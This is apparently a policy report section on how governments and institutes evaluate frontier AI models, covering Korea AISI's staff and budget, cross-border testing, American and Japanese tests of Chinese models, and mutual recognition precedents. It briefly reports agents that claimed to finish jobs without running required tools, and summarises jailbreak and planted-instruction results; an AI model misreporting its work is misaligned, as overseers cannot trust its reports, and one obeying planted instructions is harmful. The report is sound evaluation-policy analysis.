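When institutes test a model at the same time, none has to wait its turn, but each still has just as much work. McFadyen and colleagues list 12 OpenAI and Anthropic models released between April 2025 and April 2026, or about one every 33 days. An institute that spent 30 days on each model and could test only one at a time would have about three days free between models, and would fall behind if it also tested a third developer's models.

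If all three countries accepted one test, their institutes could divide the models among themselves, and each institute would receive a new model about every 100 days. Together they would spend $315,000 on each model instead of $945,000, based on the earlier estimates of $75,000 for computing and $240,000 for staff per test.

The extra $630,000 buys a lower chance of missing a danger. If each institute has a one-in-five chance of missing a particular danger, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three miss it is one in 125. The benefit is smaller when institutes use similar tests, because they tend to miss the same things.

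Governments could save some of the money they spend on testing by sharing detailed test results, without accepting each other's conclusions. Hugging Face describes developers, academics, auditors and journalists paying to run much the same tests because few publish detailed results that others can reuse. An institute that received another's full transcripts could check the grading and spend its time on different questions.

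### What a foreign evaluator adds

Any outside test needs computing power, testers, a secure connection and a contract. A foreign evaluator can add four more costs, none of which has a published price.

The developer may need a second legal agreement, written for another country's courts and disclosure laws. Testers may need new security clearances if the work involves classified information, since one government doesn't automatically accept another's vetting. Both are mostly one-time costs. If an agreement takes $100,000 in legal work and covers ten models, it adds $10,000 per model.

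Translation costs recur, and their size depends on which countries are involved. British and American organisations need little translation to work together. A Korean developer working with UK AISI would have to translate its technical documents, and the institute would need Korean speakers to judge whether the model's safeguards work as well in Korean as in English.

A foreign institute may still be cheaper. UK AISI has already built its cyber tests, so a Korean developer could use them without anyone in South Korea paying for new ones.

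Export permission is harder to plan for, because the wait could be longer than the test. An 18-day delay, like the one for Fable 5 in June, would have used up all the time UK AISI had with Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6. A developer that expects to need a licence would have to apply well before the model is ready, while it is still changing.

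## What it takes to build a national evaluation institute

A country that does not want to depend on foreign testers can build its own institute. South Korea has been trying to do so since November 2024, when Korea AISI opened in Pangyo, a technology district south of Seoul. Asia Business Daily's *Global Solidarity and Public-Private Cooperation Hub* reported that the institute's first partners included 24 companies, universities and research bodies. The institute has had more difficulty finding testers, and it has yet to report testing a frontier model before release.

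### The standing requirements

An institute needs certain things all the time, whichever model it happens to be testing:

- Technical staff, who build the tests, draw out a model's best performance and check how it got its score.
- Computing power. Developers run their own closed models, but an institute that wants to test an open-weight model usually has to run it itself.
- Experts in weapons and cyberattacks who hold security clearances and can judge whether an answer would really help an attacker. Another part of government can lend them.
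- Agreements with developers, to see closed models before release.
- Legal independence, or at least enough control over hiring, spending and publication that nobody else can quietly decide what it tests.

In September 2026, South Korean National Assembly member Lee Jeong-heon obtained figures on Korea AISI from the institute and the science ministry. The ZDNet Korea article *AI 위험 검증 강화하는 주요국…韓 안전 평가 인력 6명뿐* (김, 2026) compares them with figures for other countries, most of which also came from Lee's office.

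| | South Korea | Britain | United States | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 6 technical evaluators | About 200, including more than 100 technical staff | 34 | 31 |
| Planned staff | No figure | No figure | 80 | 60 in 2026, 200 eventually |
| Annual budget, in won | 8.9 billion | 121.6 billion | 23.2 billion | More than 80 billion, after a supplementary budget |

At 1,500 won to the dollar, the Korean budget is about $6 million and the British one about $81 million.

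Lee Jeong-heon wants more resources for the institute, so he had a reason to choose unflattering comparisons. The Korean figure also covers only the people who test models, while the American and Japanese totals may include managers and policy staff. But the comparison with Britain is between technical staff in both countries, and that gap is very large.

Britain also spends about five times as much on its institute as the United States does, yet the US institute gets early access to American models. A large budget pays for skill but doesn't secure priority access.

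### What six evaluators and five servers can do

By the estimate in the previous section, a thorough evaluation takes about 1,600 hours of specialists' time. Korea AISI evaluated 42 models between January 2025 and April 2026, or about one every eight working days. Even if its six evaluators had worked on nothing else, they would have had only about 380 hours per model. Most of these evaluations were therefore probably closer to UK AISI's automated tier than to its full one.

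More money alone wouldn't fix this. The Korean budget would cover about 18 thorough evaluations a year at the earlier estimate of $315,000 per model for computing and staff, if the institute bought nothing else. But six people working 1,800 hours each could finish fewer than seven.

The institute has five GPU servers for running AI models, two of them rented from a commercial cloud. If each holds eight H100 chips, a common arrangement, a trillion-parameter model would just fit on two servers, so the institute could run two copies at once. That is enough to question a model but not to run many long agent tests. The lawmaker's office considered the machines inadequate for testing trillion-parameter models, or models without safeguards. UK AISI, by contrast, has priority access to national computing resources worth £1.5 billion.

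Kim Myung-joo, the head of Korea AISI, has also asked the government for a test facility cut off from outside networks, which Korean companies could share. After the agent incidents of 2026, such a facility looks like a basic requirement for serious cyber testing.

South Korea could afford all this. The government plans to put 4.7 trillion won into a frontier AI programme that starts in March 2027 (Lee, 2026, *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*). One percent of that would pay for Korea AISI at its present size for five years.

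Weapons expertise may be harder to get. The risks the Korea AI Safety Institute aims to manage include models that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, but it belongs to an electronics and telecommunications laboratory, which is unlikely to have many toxicologists. It has drawn on some outside knowledge, for instance through a 2025 collaboration with the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, described in IST's *Putting Research into Policy Action* (2025). A think tank can help to map risks, but secret knowledge of programmes such as North Korea's weapons development would have to come from South Korea's own security services.

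### The published results

Korea AISI published its first evaluation in December 2025. It tested Kanana Essence 1.5, a model made by Kakao, the company behind South Korea's main messaging app, and worked with the Telecommunications Technology Association, a standards and testing body. MLex's *South Korea conducts first AI-model safety evaluation in bid to develop expertise* (2025) reports that Kanana did better on various safety benchmarks than Meta's Llama 3.1 and Mistral AI's Mistral 0.3.

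Both rival models dated from 2024, so the comparison was an easy one. Benchmark scores are also weak evidence of how well a model would resist a persistent attacker. The exercise was probably more useful as practice for the institute than as an assessment of Kanana.

In May 2026 Korea AISI published the names of the 42 models it had evaluated and the kinds of test it had used, but not the scores. 이 (2026) reported in *'깜깜이' 평가 벗는다…AI안전연구소, 모델 성적표 공개 기조로* that people in the industry suspected the institute had been reluctant to reveal how far Korean models trailed the leading foreign ones.

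In June, Kim Myung-joo promised that the institute would from then on publish as much as possible unless the company concerned refused, though he said some models might stay anonymous. The first detailed report came from a joint test with Singapore's institute of whether AI agents leak sensitive data while following ordinary instructions. Agents that were good at their tasks often handled data carelessly, and some reported finishing a job without running the tools it required. Other researchers can use the report to learn what to look for, but companies can't use it to choose between models because it labels them only A, B and C.

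The science ministry defended Korea's record in August, telling Money Today that government bodies rarely publish results for commercial models. It said Britain had done so only twice, both times in joint projects with the United States. This account is hard to reconcile with the results UK AISI had already published for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

The ministry also confirmed that Korea AISI had evaluated none of the 42 models before release. Kim Myung-joo appeared to contradict this in November, when he told 김 (2026), in *김명주 AI안전연구소장 "AI 위험은 이제 시작, 쓰지 않은 사람도 피해자 된다"*, that the institute had developed the ability to find risks before launch. His examples included checks before Kakao and the National Assembly deployed AI. Both accounts may be right, because an institute can check a new service before it opens even if the underlying model has been public for months.

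### Agreements without early access

By the middle of 2026, South Korea had agreements with the three best-known American developers. The science ministry signed one with Google DeepMind in April and one with Anthropic on 18 June. Korea AISI signed one with OpenAI on 17 June.

OpenAI and South Korea's AI Safety Institute agreed to share methods and benchmarks for testing high-risk abilities, and to exchange technical information for tests that reflect Korean language and society. According to *오픈AI, 보안 이어 '안전' 韓과 협력 강화…AI안전연구소와 MOU* (박, 2026), this was OpenAI's fourth agreement with a national institute, after those with the United States, Britain and Japan.

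The relationship could also help South Korea apply its AI Basic Act, the country's general AI law. The act uses a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations in training to decide which developers have certain transparency duties. No model had triggered those duties as of June 2026, but when one does, regulators will need the developer's help to establish how much computing its training used.

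As far as is publicly known, none of this had given the institute an unreleased model to test. In November Kim Myung-joo still listed access to models among the problems the institute had to solve. He said companies don't invite an institute in merely because it wants to evaluate them, so South Korea would have to win access through diplomacy and law while it improved its testing.

The timing of the Anthropic agreement illustrates his point. The two sides planned to study misuse in Korean and to attack AI agents to find their weaknesses. But they signed six days after Washington barred all foreigners from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Fable 5 remained unavailable for the agreement's first 12 days.

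### Independence from a state laboratory

Korea AISI is part of the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a state laboratory under the science ministry. Lee Jeong-heon argues that this arrangement makes it harder to recruit specialists and to evaluate models independently. He wants to amend the AI Basic Act to make the institute legally independent, with its own budget and control over its staff.

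Control over hiring would probably help, since a laboratory's ordinary pay and promotion rules are unlikely to suit people whom AI developers also want to hire. But legal independence can't explain why the British and American institutes are strong, because both are part of government departments. The amendment would not give Korea AISI access to an unreleased model either.

A new budget line would also leave another kind of dependence in place. The institute's aims include helping Korean AI companies compete and expand abroad, according to Korea AISI's *Creating a Better Future with Safe and Trustworthy AI*. The institute would still be tempted to go easy on those companies.

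### Japan and Singapore

Japan is trying to catch up by expanding its institute to a long-term target of 200 people, the current size of Britain's. The institute's work so far goes well beyond testing. Japan AISI's *AI セーフティ年次レポート 2025* (2026) covers evaluation guides, international standards, conformity assessment (checking that a product meets a standard) and projects with industry. Hiring testers will not automatically make an institute with such a broad role a match for UK AISI, which has years of practice on unreleased models.

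Singapore has chosen a narrower role. In the double-blind trial described earlier, its institute tested a private Google model with prompts written for Singapore. Singapore also has private testing companies. One of them, AIDX, has a database of about 10,000 test cases and scores a model from one to five on each test, according to *AI도 출시 전 '안전검사'…AIDX가 키우는 싱가포르 제3자 검증 생태계* (정, 2026).

Kim Myung-joo wants something similar in South Korea. He says his institute can't do every safety evaluation, because testing whether a model helps with chemical weapons takes different expertise from testing whether it is addictive to teenagers. He would have specialist companies handle separate fields. South Korea would have to train the specialists first. Park Ji-hwan, who runs ThinkForBL, a Korean company that sells training in AI reliability, says that no Korean programme offers a full curriculum in the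 subject.

### Borrowing the tools

A new institute doesn't have to write all its own software. The AI Security Institute shares many of its tools, and the best known is Inspect, a free program for building and running evaluations. The main parts of a test in Inspect are a dataset of tasks, a "solver" that determines how the model approaches them, and a "scorer" that marks the results.

Suppose a Korean tester wants to know whether an AI office assistant will reveal customers' identity numbers. The tester writes 200 tasks in Korean, picks a ready-made solver that lets the model use tools, and writes a scorer that searches the output for the numbers. Inspect then runs the tasks on one model after another and logs each run. Singapore's institute can translate the tasks and repeat the test with the same files.

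This has already made cooperation easier. According to Korea AISI, the joint tests that the United States, Britain, Singapore and Japan led within the International Network used Inspect and Moonshot, a similar tool from Singapore. Institutes that use the same software can compare results without first reconciling how each one counted failures.

A new institute saves far more by borrowing tests than by borrowing software. If Britain shared its 71 cyber challenges with Korea AISI, running them on a model as expensive as Mythos Preview would cost the Korean institute at most $71,000, or about 1.2 percent of its annual budget. Building comparable challenges would take months of skilled work and might also require unpublished software flaws, which cost $50,000 or more each.

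Britain can't publish its best test questions without spoiling them, so it would have to share them privately with institutes it trusts. An institute that uses Inspect also still needs a biologist who can tell whether an answer is dangerous, so the program lowers the cost of starting an institute much more than the cost of running a good one.

### The case for national capacity

The argument that testing abroad would leak Korean developers' technology has not been prominent in South Korea's public debate. The issue may not have come up in practice, since no Korean developer is publicly known to have offered an unreleased model to a foreign institute.

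The closest thing to it is a more general call for self-reliance. At a government seminar on 1 October, Lee Han-ul, a vice-president of the AI security company AIM Intelligence, urged South Korea to develop the ability to evaluate and control AI models independently while also cooperating with other countries. According to *하정우 부위원장 "안전한 프론티어 AI 역량 확보는 선택 아닌 필수"...'속도조절'은 후순위* (서, 2026), Lee pointed to the state of Korean AI security and of companies' preparations, not to leaks. His company would presumably also benefit from more domestic testing.

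The Korean case for a national institute rests on other claims: that foreign access can disappear, that local conditions need local tests, and that countries that want a say in the rules have to be able to test.

#### Foreign access can disappear

Ha Jung-woo, the standing vice-chairman of South Korea's presidential AI strategy council, warned in August that export controls on the best models could return at any time. He cited the June order against Anthropic (Nam, 2026, *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks*). *Why South Korea is racing to build a sovereign AI model* (Park, 2026) reports that such fears had already sped up the government's efforts to control the AI systems that defend critical infrastructure. Britain's reported 17-day loss of early access in the autumn suggests that being a close ally does not guarantee access.

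But Britain had the kind of institute that South Korea wants to build, and still lost its access. Korea AISI can't make the US government release an American model. Ha's warning is a better argument for developing Korean models, which is mainly how he used it, or for bargaining with something the Americans need. In June, *Ban on foreign access to Anthropic models highlights need for AI sovereignty* (Nam, 2026) reported calls for South Korea to use its position in the chip supply chain as leverage.

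A national institute protects a country if it can no longer rely on evaluations done by others. If the American institute stops publishing reports, or UK AISI has no time to test a Korean model, South Korea can run the test itself. That is a good reason to have testers, but having them doesn't give the country any warning about a closed foreign model before launch.

#### Local conditions need local tests

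Kim Myung-joo says that the same model can get different safety results in Korean and in English, so a good score abroad doesn't show that it is safe for Korean users. Similarly, a British cyber test is unlikely to cover Hangul, the word processor that Korean government offices use.

Korean developers also modify foreign models, and no foreign institute will check the results. According to *Nearly half of new Korean AI services based on Chinese foundation models* (Lee, 2026), Korean developers published 1,845 models on the sharing site Hugging Face between January and August 2026, and 49.3 percent of them, about 910, were built on Chinese models. American officials may test the Chinese original, but they have little reason to examine a Korean company's version, even though further training can weaken the model's safeguards.

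This is the most convincing part of the case, but it doesn't require an institute on the British scale. A small team with good Korean speakers can test safeguards through an ordinary account. Many dangerous abilities depend little on language. If a model can design a toxin when asked in English, Korean testers gain little by confirming it. South Korea could use foreign results for basic capabilities and concentrate its own testing on Korean language, laws and software.

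#### Countries that can test get a hearing

Kim Myung-joo believes that South Korea must quickly acquire both frontier technology and the ability to evaluate it to take part in international discussions of AI governance. Remarks by Brad Smith, Microsoft's vice-chair, give this some support. In October he said that Britain was well placed to lead on international safety standards, partly because it has an institute that can test advanced models and partly because Washington might accept British standards more readily than European ones (김, 2026, *AI 안전 평가 선도하는 영국…한국도 국제무대 나설 수 있을까*).

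Testing is only one way to gain influence over safety standards, however. According to 김 (2026), in *AI 안전도 '그들만의 리그'…기술 가진 자가 규칙 만든다*, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have been discussing a joint standards body, provisionally called SAFA, that would deal with how to test frontier models and respond to accidents. These companies have influence because they make the models, and an institute with excellent testers might still be excluded from the discussions. The EU has influence because companies want to sell there.

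South Korea has also influenced the rules by a slower route. Researchers at ETRI spent more than five years leading work on ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, an international standard for testing AI systems, and didn't need early access to GPT-6 to do it. Countries can therefore be heard without testing frontier models themselves, but evidence from its own tests would give South Korea more to contribute when governments argue about a particular danger.

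### Scarce people and the case for specialising

Every country that builds an institute is looking for much the same people. To meet their targets, the United States and Japan will need 215 more staff between them, more than UK AISI employs in total. South Korea's frontier programme may compete with Korea AISI for engineers, though it may also train some who later become evaluators.

The institutes would then repeat much of one another's work. Korea AISI's list of 42 models included major foreign ones, but the institute published no scores, so nobody abroad could learn from the repeated work.

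One proposal is for smaller states to specialise. Suppose a competent team for one field of testing needs ten people. An institute covering four fields (cyber, biological and chemical weapons, loss of control, and safeguards) would need 40. Four countries would need 160 people in total if each built a complete institute, but 40 if each took one field. Korea AISI has six people for all four fields, or one and a half per field. Its joint test with Singapore is a modest step towards sharing the work.

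Specialising brings back the dependence that a national institute is supposed to reduce. If Japan handled cyber tests for the group and then stopped sharing results, South Korea would need years to replace them. Governments may also all volunteer for the cheap fields, such as testing in their own language, and leave others to pay for biologists and unpublished software flaws. The country in charge of biological tests would still need developers to give it access to their models.

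South Korea would probably do best to specialise in the testing that foreign evaluators will not do for it: safeguards in Korean, agents working with Korean software, and Korean versions of open-weight models. It would also need a few generalists in the other fields to judge whether the foreign tests it relies on were any good. They should notice, for example, if a foreign institute had stopped its agents at 10 million tokens when some of the tasks needed 50 million.

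## Whether a country can be trusted to judge its own developers

Korea AISI has to look for faults in Korean models while helping their developers expand abroad. The American institute has a similar conflict on a larger scale. NIST says the institute's tasks include testing American models and helping to "ensure U.S. dominance" of international standards. People in other countries may reasonably wonder whether an institute with those tasks would tell them if an American model were dangerous.

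### Independence from the company and from the state

An evaluator is independent of a developer if the developer can't sway its findings, whether by paying it, cutting off its access or vetoing its report. It is independent of the developer's government if officials can't sway its findings, for instance by controlling its budget or choosing its leaders.

An evaluator can be independent of developers without being independent of their government, and vice versa. The US government, not OpenAI, funds CAISI and chooses its director. The US government doesn't run Irregular, a security-testing company in Tel Aviv, but American developers are its customers.

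UK AISI is more independent than most evaluators, both of American developers and of the US government. British taxpayers fund it, and neither OpenAI nor the White House appoints its staff. But it needs a developer's consent to test an unreleased model, and the US government's request in September to withhold models showed that Washington can also obstruct testing.

### The case for a foreign judge

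Governments want their own companies to win, so a government could press its institute to judge a domestic model leniently or withhold a bad result. A foreign institute has no such stake, the argument goes, so its findings are easier to believe.

Governments clearly have this interest, but they also have others. A country's own citizens and agencies are often the first to use a new model and to suffer if it is unsafe. In June a US government order led Anthropic, an American company, to switch off Fable 5 at considerable cost.

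There is no public example of a national institute softening a test to help a domestic developer, but the withholding of results is better documented. Korea AISI withheld the scores of 42 models, and members of Congress have asked why the American institute stopped releasing some of its reports. NIST's list of the American institute's publications includes evaluations from 2025 and 2026 of the Chinese models DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM. The last pre-release test on the list is one the institute ran jointly with Britain before it was renamed in June 2025. Since then, American models have appeared in the institute's listed reports mainly for comparison with Chinese ones.

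The claim that a foreign institute has no stake is the weakest part of the argument. A rival country's institute may want the model to fail, while a friendly country's institute may want to please the developer so that it gets invited back. UK AISI doesn't seem to have favored the developer in this way, since it published its unflattering findings about GPT-6 Astra.

Readers can partly allow for these interests by giving the most trust to a finding when the institute that made it would have preferred the opposite. Suppose one model in five is dangerous. If a biased home institute clears all the safe models and half of the dangerous ones, one in nine of the models it clears will be dangerous, but it will be right about every model it condemns. If a hostile institute condemns all the dangerous models and half of the safe ones, two in three of the models it condemns will be safe, but it will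 be right about every model it clears.

### American tests of Chinese models

The American institute published its main evaluations of Chinese models as CAISI, and they are the best evidence of how a rival behaves as a judge. In September 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely than the American frontier models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. Later reports covered newer models:

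| Model | Published | A result that counts against it | A result in its favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | September 2025 | With a common jailbreak, the most secure one answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models | None in the summary, unless rising downloads count |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | About 8 months behind the leading American models | Cheaper than a comparable American model on 5 of 7 benchmarks |
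| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Never refused to help in 10 tests of writing attack code | No publicly available hijacking attack worked on it |
| Kimi K3 (tested with UK AISI) | July 2026 | Reached step 17 of a 32-step simulated attack on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models | Outperformed GLM-5.2, which averaged step 11 |

For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI tested a foreign model without needing the developer's cooperation. It downloaded the weights and ran the model on its own cloud servers rather than through Z.ai's service, so Z.ai saw none of the questions and CAISI saw nothing that Z.ai hadn't already published. CAISI followed Z.ai's recommended settings and reproduced two of the company's own scores to check that it had set the model up properly.

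The American half of the comparison did require cooperation, because CAISI measured the American models' capabilities on versions the public can't use, with filters and other system-level safeguards switched off.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* appeared on 23 July, a few days before the model's developer, Moonshot, planned to release the weights. The foreign institutes ran only some of their cyber tests because of how the model was hosted, and they had less freedom than they would have had with their own copy.

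#### Measurement and salesmanship

Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, called the DeepSeek report an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and concluded that "American AI dominates". He was similarly triumphant about the Kimi K3 results. Critics of the DeepSeek report complained that it compared free models with expensive closed ones and gave little support for its warnings about national security. The first complaint is only partly fair, because one of the four American models was gpt-oss, which OpenAI also gives away. But the institute counted how often each model repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives, and its summary lists no equivalent test for American propaganda.

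The later reports are more balanced, though they still require some trust. DeepSeek's own figures put V4 Pro about two months behind the best American models, while CAISI put it eight months behind. CAISI had chosen its benchmarks in advance, so it couldn't pick the ones on which DeepSeek did badly. However, two of the three benchmarks it named as showing the gap are not public. Keeping them private makes it harder for DeepSeek to train on the questions, but it also prevents Chinese evaluators from rerunning the tests.

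In its safeguard tests, CAISI tested American models with all their usual filters but GLM-5.2 as a bare download. This is the right comparison for assessing what a criminal can run at home, but it is less useful for judging how careful Z.ai is with its own customers. CAISI warned that tests of Z.ai's service might produce different results.

A rival country would have even more reason to judge foreign developers unfairly if test results decided who could sell there. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes giving American and Chinese models the same safety tests, possibly as a condition of entering the market. Another Just Security article calls for the US government to write testing standards with American developers, and predicts that no existing Chinese model would come close to meeting them. Chinese companies would then be tested against standards that their American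 competitors had helped write.

### A second opinion from Japan

Anyone can check some of the American numbers, because the models and one of the main benchmarks are public. ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and scores the attacks it builds on a scale of 0 to 16. Japan AISI used it in October 2026 to test GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, as 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reported. Converted to percentages, the available scores are:

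| Model | Z.ai's score | Japan AISI's score | CAISI's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Not given | 21% | 21%, or 24% in the joint report with UK AISI |
| GLM-5.3 | 54% | 52% | 61%, taking the best of three attempts |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Not given | 33% | 38% |

A Chinese company, an American agency and a Japanese one thus got fairly similar results despite their different interests, although Japan AISI normally allowed only one attempt per task. CAISI's score for GLM-5.3 was higher than the developer's own. It is also hard to say whether a biased American tester would have raised or lowered the score, since a low score would support the claim that American AI dominates and a high one would support restrictions on a dangerous Chinese model.

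Japan AISI nearly made a serious error in judging the Chinese model GLM-5.3. In the first run, the model scored only 0.61 out of 16, below the older GLM-5.2. The testers found from the records that in 32 of the 41 tasks it had never submitted anything to the scoring tool. They changed three settings, mostly to do with how the test software handled the model's earlier reasoning, and its score rose to 8.34, ahead of Opus 4.8 at 5.22.

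An institute that wanted GLM-5.3 to look weak could have published the first number without lying. Bias may well enter evaluations this way, when people choose which surprising results to investigate. A second institute can catch this bias cheaply if the model is open. Running GLM-5.3 on all 41 tasks cost Japan AISI an estimated $679 in usage fees and took about 74 hours.

### How China tests its own models

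China's counterpart to the national institutes is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a coalition of universities, laboratories and government research bodies that began work in February 2025. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) found in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* that it mainly represents China abroad and does not test models itself. Some of its members do test models, including the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research body under the industry ministry. They check for some of the same dangers as Western institutes, such as help making hazardous chemicals, and also for answers that the Chinese government thinks would damage the country's image.

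CAICT has the most regular programme. In 2026 it invited companies to register their models, scheduled the tests for June and July, and said it would then issue certificates and publish results. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* also describes a round from July 2025 covering 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu (now Z.ai). CAICT placed one in its "controllable" risk category and rated three low risk, nine medium and two high. The two high ratings show that CAICT is willing to give a leading Chinese company an unfavourable result.

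But most of CAICT's reported results are anonymous. For example, CAICT reported that attacks designed to draw out harmful content had become far more successful against one Chinese reasoning model released in 2025, with a 200 percent rise in harmful output, but it did not name the model. Outsiders therefore can't repeat the test or avoid the model. They also can't tell whether companies decline to register the models they are worried about.

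Foreigners can download the many Chinese models with public weights and run their own tests. They can't do that with closed Chinese models, or check what a developer did before release. Z.ai delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights by about two weeks in August to finish security assessments and strengthen its safeguards. Baptista and Chen quote an expert who knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly citing safety as the reason for such a delay. The delay is encouraging, but the assessments were up to Z.ai.

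Foreign governments also have no obvious counterpart in Beijing. At least eight Chinese ministries, agencies and other bodies have an interest in frontier AI, but Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI* concludes that none is clearly in charge of evaluating its risks. If American officials wanted to exchange test results, they would first have to work out who could represent China.

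### Could a third country judge for both?

In September 2026 Kim Myung-joo, the head of Korea AISI, said that South Korea would volunteer if the United States and China needed another country to evaluate their models. The two powers had begun discussing AI safety, and Washington had proposed that each report serious AI accidents to the other. Neither can easily inspect the other's most important systems, so these reports might be hard to check. *AI 위험 검증하는 나라로…韓, '제3자 평가국' 노린다* (김, 2026) reports that Kim called his idea only a hope until South Korea has the technology and skills for the job.

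Britain is the more obvious candidate on skill, and Kim himself considers it the world leader in frontier evaluation. But Britain is one of America's closest intelligence partners and published its Kimi K3 results jointly with CAISI, so Chinese officials are unlikely to consider it neutral. They might not trust South Korea much more, since it is an American military ally, although its economy depends heavily on trade with China.

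Besides competent testers, a third country would need a place to run closed models from both sides without being able to copy them. Enclaves like those in the Google trial might help, but they run on American chips, which China has little reason to trust. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) proposes a data centre that both sides would verify and that could run computations without revealing private data. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (2026), Shih, Song and other Chinese and Western researchers emphasise developing verification methods that both countries trust and caution that existing methods vary in maturity. The American institute has signed a research agreement with OpenMined, the nonprofit behind the two secrecy trials, so it is at least interested in the technology.

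The host country would also need rules for reporting what it finds. Suppose Korean testers discover that an unreleased Chinese model can shut down power stations. Beijing will regret having taken part if they tell Washington, but the test achieves little if they tell nobody. One solution would be to agree on a danger threshold beforehand and tell both capitals at the same time whether the model exceeds it. Both would still have to believe that the Korean government would resist pressure from its ally to reveal more.

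The United States has less reason to agree than China does. American officials can already download and test leading Chinese models, but Chinese officials have no equivalent way to examine the best closed American models. The US government might also need to license the transfer of its companies' models, and some American officials already object to British testers seeing them early. The US position could change if Chinese developers stopped publishing weights. Z.ai took a small step in that direction with GLM-5.3 by reserving the most sensitive cyber functions for verified users.

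Elon Musk has suggested that American and Chinese labs review each other's models. This would solve the shortage of skilled testers, but would give the job to the people with the most to gain from copying the model or finding fault with it.

A more modest version of the third-country idea already works. Japan tested Chinese and American models side by side and published a result in which the Chinese model did better. Other countries can do the same with any model they can download or buy access to, without permission from China or the United States. Only tests of unreleased closed models would need the difficult agreement Kim has in mind.

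### Private evaluators

Private organisations can work across borders more easily than governments can. Apollo Research, which began in London, tests American models for deception. Irregular works for American developers, and its *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes tests it ran on its own copy of Kimi K3. Neither organisation needs a minister's approval to publish an embarrassing finding about a national champion, so private evaluators partly solve the problem of governments hiding results.

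They help less with independence from the developers. Even METR, which accepts no payment for its evaluations, needed OpenAI's approval for what it published about GPT-5.6 Sol. The test of Kimi K3 raises a further concern because the evaluator, Irregular, has customers that compete with the model's developer. Irregular called the model strong on bounded cybersecurity tasks, which suggests it wasn't trying to disparage it, but a Chinese company might still prefer an evaluator with no American clients.

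Personal ties create similar doubts. METR investigated an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, and one of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR said he joined after the investigation had ended. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some White House officials and AI executives regard the existing evaluation groups as too close to the companies. Others reply that the field is small and that former lab employees are among the few people qualified to do the work. Both are probably right, and publishing test records would do more to settle doubts about a particular result than finding testers with no ties to OpenAI.

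Private evaluators are also subject to their own countries' laws. METR is American, so a US export order could stop it from sharing technical details with a foreign government, just as it could stop Anthropic. No government has to act on a private evaluator's findings, either. If METR warned that a model was unsafe, South Korean officials would have to decide whether METR's tests were good enough to justify keeping the model out of the country's hospitals.

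## How mutual recognition works in other fields

Regulators in other industries have long had to decide whether another country's tests are good enough. American drug inspectors can't visit every European factory that ships pills to the United States, and European aviation engineers can't recheck every part of a Boeing. Their governments usually solve this with mutual recognition, an agreement under which each party accepts the other's evaluations as its own.

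### What counts as mutual recognition

Under mutual recognition, each party has a duty to accept the other's results. People sometimes also use the term for looser cooperation between governments.

| Arrangement | What the parties agree to | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Information sharing | They pass on what they know, and the recipient can ignore it | From 2003, American and European drug regulators exchanged confidential information |
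| Joint testing | They test together, then decide separately | European flight crews took part in a joint evaluation of new pilot training for the Boeing 737 MAX |
| Common standard | They test by the same rules but need not accept each other's results | China bases a national standard on the Common Criteria for security products but is outside the recognition arrangement |
| One-way reliance | One side uses the other's results, and the other owes it nothing in return | Some countries accept Common Criteria certificates but issue none |
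| Mutual recognition | Each side accepts the other's results | American and EU regulators rely on each other's inspections of medicine factories |

Accepting another authority's result can mean accepting its facts or its decision. For medicines, the EU and the United States agreed to accept the facts. Their agreement, in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Decision No 1/2017* (2017), defines accepting an inspection document as relying on its "factual findings". If an Italian inspector reports a contaminated filling line, American officials treat the contamination as established but decide for themselves whether to block the drug. Aviation authorities sometimes accept the decision too. EASA's *EU - USA Bilateral Agreement* describes a route by which one authority's approval is valid in the other's system without further technical review.

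Governments usually set up mutual recognition in five steps:

1. They agree on a standard, or establish that their separate standards are close enough.
2. Each government approves the bodies that will do the testing, which may be private laboratories or its own inspectors.
3. Each side examines the other's work, preferably by watching a real evaluation.
4. They start accepting each other's results, often for only some products.
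5. They keep a right to refuse a result and repeat the checks every few years.

Few governments would sign a mutual recognition agreement without the right to refuse a foreign certificate, because a minister who had to accept every certificate would also have to answer for the harm when one turned out to be wrong.

### The Common Criteria for security products

The Common Criteria are an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as firewalls, operating systems and smart cards. They are the closest precedent for testing frontier models because the testers see confidential designs.

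Suppose a French company wants to sell a firewall to several governments. It pays a laboratory licensed by the French authorities and gives it the product and design documents. The laboratory tests the firewall, looks for weaknesses and writes a technical report. A certification body backed by the French government reviews the work and issues a certificate. Other members of the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement then accept the certificate, relying on a published summary, without seeing the design.

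This saves the company money and protects its secrets. If ten countries each insisted on their own evaluation, ten laboratories would hold the design documents, whereas with recognition only one does. But the other nine governments have to trust a laboratory that they didn't choose and that the company is paying.

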